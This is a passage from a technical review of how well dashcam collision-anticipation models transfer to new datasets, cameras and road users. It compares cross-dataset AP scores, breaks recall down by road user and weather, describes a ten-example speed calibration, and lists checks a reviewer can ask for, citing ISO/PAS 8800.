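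The two datasets are also not fully independent. *Cognitive Accident Prediction in Driving Scenes* (2022) says the original CAP collection was built from web video and from CCD, A3D, DoTA and the same team's DADA-2000. That collection has 11,727 videos, and the CAP and DADA-2000 parts used in the newer study add up to 11,728, so the CAP part probably leaves out the DADA-2000 videos. But the same team annotated both parts, so the test involves little or no change in what the labels mean.

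Nexar differs from CAP in its cameras, country and labels, and it includes near-misses. Average recall on Nexar was 0.149 lower without Nexar training than with it. The researchers call the drop slight, but it is 29% of the score. They suggest that differences in geography, camera setup and traffic patterns caused it, but their test can't separate the effects of the three.

The better Nexar model was trained on CAP and then on Nexar, so the comparison measures the benefit of adding local labels to a large general collection, which is closer to the choice most developers face. It doesn't show whether CAP or Nexar is the better training set. Based on the published differences, local training raised average recall from 0.53 to about 0.61 half a second before the event, and from 0.34 to about 0.57 one second before. One possible reason for the larger gain at one second is that the last moments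 before a crash look similar everywhere, while earlier signs depend more on local traffic.

### Between DoTA and DADA-2000

Vipulananthan and colleagues held more of the conditions constant. They used only accidents involving the ego-vehicle, cut both datasets into five-second clips and reduced DADA-2000 to DoTA's ten frames per second. They compared their model, STAGNet, with an earlier graph-based model called Graph(Graph) and two versions of UString, one that describes each object by its picture and one that uses only the position and size of the box around it. The table gives AP.

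| Model | DADA to DADA | DoTA to DADA | DoTA to DoTA | DADA to DoTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 40.8% | 40.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| UString, boxes only | 56.8% | 46.4% | 63.2% | 54.9% |
| UString | 64.0% | 48.3% | 75.4% | 55.6% |
| Graph(Graph) | 84.0% | 61.3% | 83.5% | 68.6% |
| STAGNet | 95.4% | 67.5% | 92.7% | 80.2% |

STAGNet scored 28 points lower on DADA-2000 and 13 points lower on DoTA when it was trained on the other dataset. It still did better than the older models and much better than guessing. Its average warning time hardly changed (3.28 seconds instead of 3.08 on DADA-2000, and 3.13 instead of 3.23 on DoTA), so warning time alone would not have revealed the drop.

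For a buyer, a model's score on the new roads matters more than how far the score dropped. The version of UString that used only boxes lost less than the full version, but it started lower and finished slightly below it in both cross-tests.

Vipulananthan and colleagues attribute the losses to video quality. DoTA has a higher bit rate, so a model trained on it may rely on fine detail that compression has removed from DADA-2000. This fits the larger loss when a DoTA-trained model is tested on DADA-2000. Compressing the DoTA test clips to DADA-2000's bit rate would test this explanation. If the DoTA-trained model's AP falls by a similar amount, compression is probably the main cause.

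Datasets may also differ in the kinds of road they show. *Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception* (2024), which introduced MM-AU, lists 71% of DADA-2000's videos as highway and 65% of DoTA's as urban. But it lists 1,420 highway videos in DADA-2000 and only 1,082 in all of MM-AU, which contains DADA-2000. The two counts must be based on different definitions of "highway", so the definitions behind road-type figures need checking.

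The datasets have 1,490 and 2,299 clips, so their size is unlikely to explain the losses. Pretraining may reduce the losses. Orlova and colleagues' pretrained models lost less than five points of AUC between the same two collections, but that study used a different measure and different clips.

The test set and scoring method can affect results as much as the model does. *FLaRA* (2026) reports that its model, trained on Nexar, beat BADAS, apparently Nexar's open model, by 18.4 points of AP on DAD without further training. If it used the version of DAD limited to the ego-vehicle's own accidents, that result is based on 13 positives. On that version, rescoring alone raised the AP of Nexar's open model by more than 18.4 points.

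### Recall by road user

Domain shift can also occur within one country and one type of camera, when a video shows a kind of road user that was missing from the model's training set. At a threshold of 0.85, Goldshmidt and colleagues found that BADAS-Open's recall was lower for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than for vehicles, and lowest for animals. Recall dropped only slightly for trucks and buses.

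The vehicle events came from the Nexar test set and the others from additional footage, so differences between the two sources could explain part of the gap. More training data may not close the gap completely, since Goldshmidt and colleagues still found animals the hardest group for BADAS-2.0.

An overall recall figure can hide such a gap. Suppose a model catches 95% of events with vehicles and other objects, 70% of those with pedestrians or cyclists, and 40% of those with animals. The table applies these rates to the near-misses in two of the collections described earlier.

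| | 100-Car, Virginia | Japanese taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles and other | 745 | 1,714 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 6 | 2,880 |
| Animals | 10 | Not listed separately |
| Overall recall | 94% | 79% |

The model detects each kind of event as well in Japan as in Virginia, but its overall recall is 15 points lower in Japan because the mix of road users is different. In Virginia, a model that missed every pedestrian would lose only about half a point of overall recall. Recall also gives every missed event the same weight, although a collision is far more likely to kill a pedestrian than the occupants of another car.

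Rare weather causes the same difficulty. Of the 11,727 videos in MM-AU, 10,116 are sunny and 57 are foggy, according to *Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception*. A random tenth of the dataset would include about six foggy clips, and a model that caught all six could still have a true miss rate in fog of up to 39%. *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* reports that its model fails mainly in poor visibility, such as snow or strong sunlight from the front.

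### Correcting a speed estimate with ten examples

Some errors on a new camera are easy to correct. BADAS-3.0's speed estimates, for example, are off by a roughly constant factor on unfamiliar cameras. On the Waymo dataset, they averaged about 76% of the true speed. Goldshmidt and colleagues correct this in four steps:

1. Take ten two-second windows from the new camera for which the true speed is known.
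2. Divide the sum of the true speeds by the sum of the estimates to get a factor, k.
3. Leave the estimates alone if k is within 5% of 1, or within two standard errors of it.
4. Otherwise, move k slightly towards 1, using (10k + 1)/11, and multiply all later estimates by the result.

If the true speeds add up to 120 m/s and the estimates to 91, k is 1.32, which step 4 reduces to 1.29. A later estimate of 10 m/s then becomes 12.9. The table shows the average error on windows that the researchers didn't use to calculate k.

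| Dataset | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 3.22 m/s | 0.56 m/s |
| Waymo | 1.68 m/s | 0.70 m/s |
| Argoverse 2 Sensor | 0.84 m/s | 0.46 m/s |
| PhysicalAI (familiar camera) | 0.55 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
| nuScenes | 0.50 m/s | 0.50 m/s |

KITTI needed the largest correction even though its focal length, relative to the width of the picture, was within the range used in training, so a familiar lens does not guarantee a correct scale. The correction can also make estimates worse when they are already fairly accurate. In a separate check on the familiar PhysicalAI camera, an early version of the correction rule raised the error in the estimated two-second path from 0.31 to 0.37 metres. Goldshmidt and colleagues recommend using the uncorrected estimates for cameras within the training range.

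Ten examples are enough because the correction has only one unknown and every window of ordinary driving provides information about it. A new kind of event is much harder to learn. To anticipate collisions with deer, a network has to recognise deer at different distances and in different light, and tell one about to cross from one that is grazing. Ten clips of such collisions cover little of that variety and take far longer to collect than ten windows of ordinary driving.

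Multiplying all collision scores by the same positive number also leaves their order unchanged, so it can't improve AP or AUC. Goldshmidt and colleagues apply their correction only to speed and distance, not to the collision score.

The closest equivalent for a collision model is to choose a new threshold using video of ordinary local driving. Ten hours of video contain 18,000 two-second windows, and a threshold that 18 of them exceed gives about 1.8 false alarms an hour on similar roads. But if the model scores a deer about to cross at 0.02 and an empty road at 0.03, any threshold low enough to detect the deer will also trigger false alarms on empty road.

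### Checks for a reviewer

Someone who has to approve or buy a model can ask the developer for:

- a test on video from a source that supplied no training or pretraining data, after a search for shared videos;
- the label definitions, the number of positives and negatives, and the AP from guessing for each test set;
- false alarms per hour of ordinary driving in the new place, at a threshold chosen beforehand;
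- recall for each road user and weather condition, with the number of events and a margin of error, and a clear statement of which conditions nobody has tested;
- results before and after any local correction, on clips that played no part in it.

Cross-tests can easily omit ordinary driving. Wang and colleagues tested their warning system on 2,211 simulated collisions filmed by fixed roadside cameras. It raised an alarm before 88.9% of them, on average 7.3 seconds ahead, and they concluded that it transfers well to this viewpoint. But every clip contained a collision, so a system that always raised the alarm would have scored 100%. Showing that the system responds to danger would also require a test on uneventful roadside video.

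Reviewers can also cite international standards when asking about data. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, excluding mopeds. It covers a collision warning built into a new car, but probably not an add-on dashcam that only sorts recordings for people to review. The document focuses mainly on machine learning, and ISO says it describes properties that can support a claim that a system poses no unreasonable risk.

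An ISO draft dated August 2024 has a clause on data, including general requirements, and a separate part on metrics and thresholds. A reviewer can ask the manufacturer how it met each requirement and threshold, and which road users, places and weather its data cover. ISO 21448 covers the related problem of hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system can't handle the situation. For example, a model could run as designed and still score a deer as safe.

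A safety case should also state which edition of ISO/PAS 8800 it follows, because ISO has listed the document for revision since February 2026.
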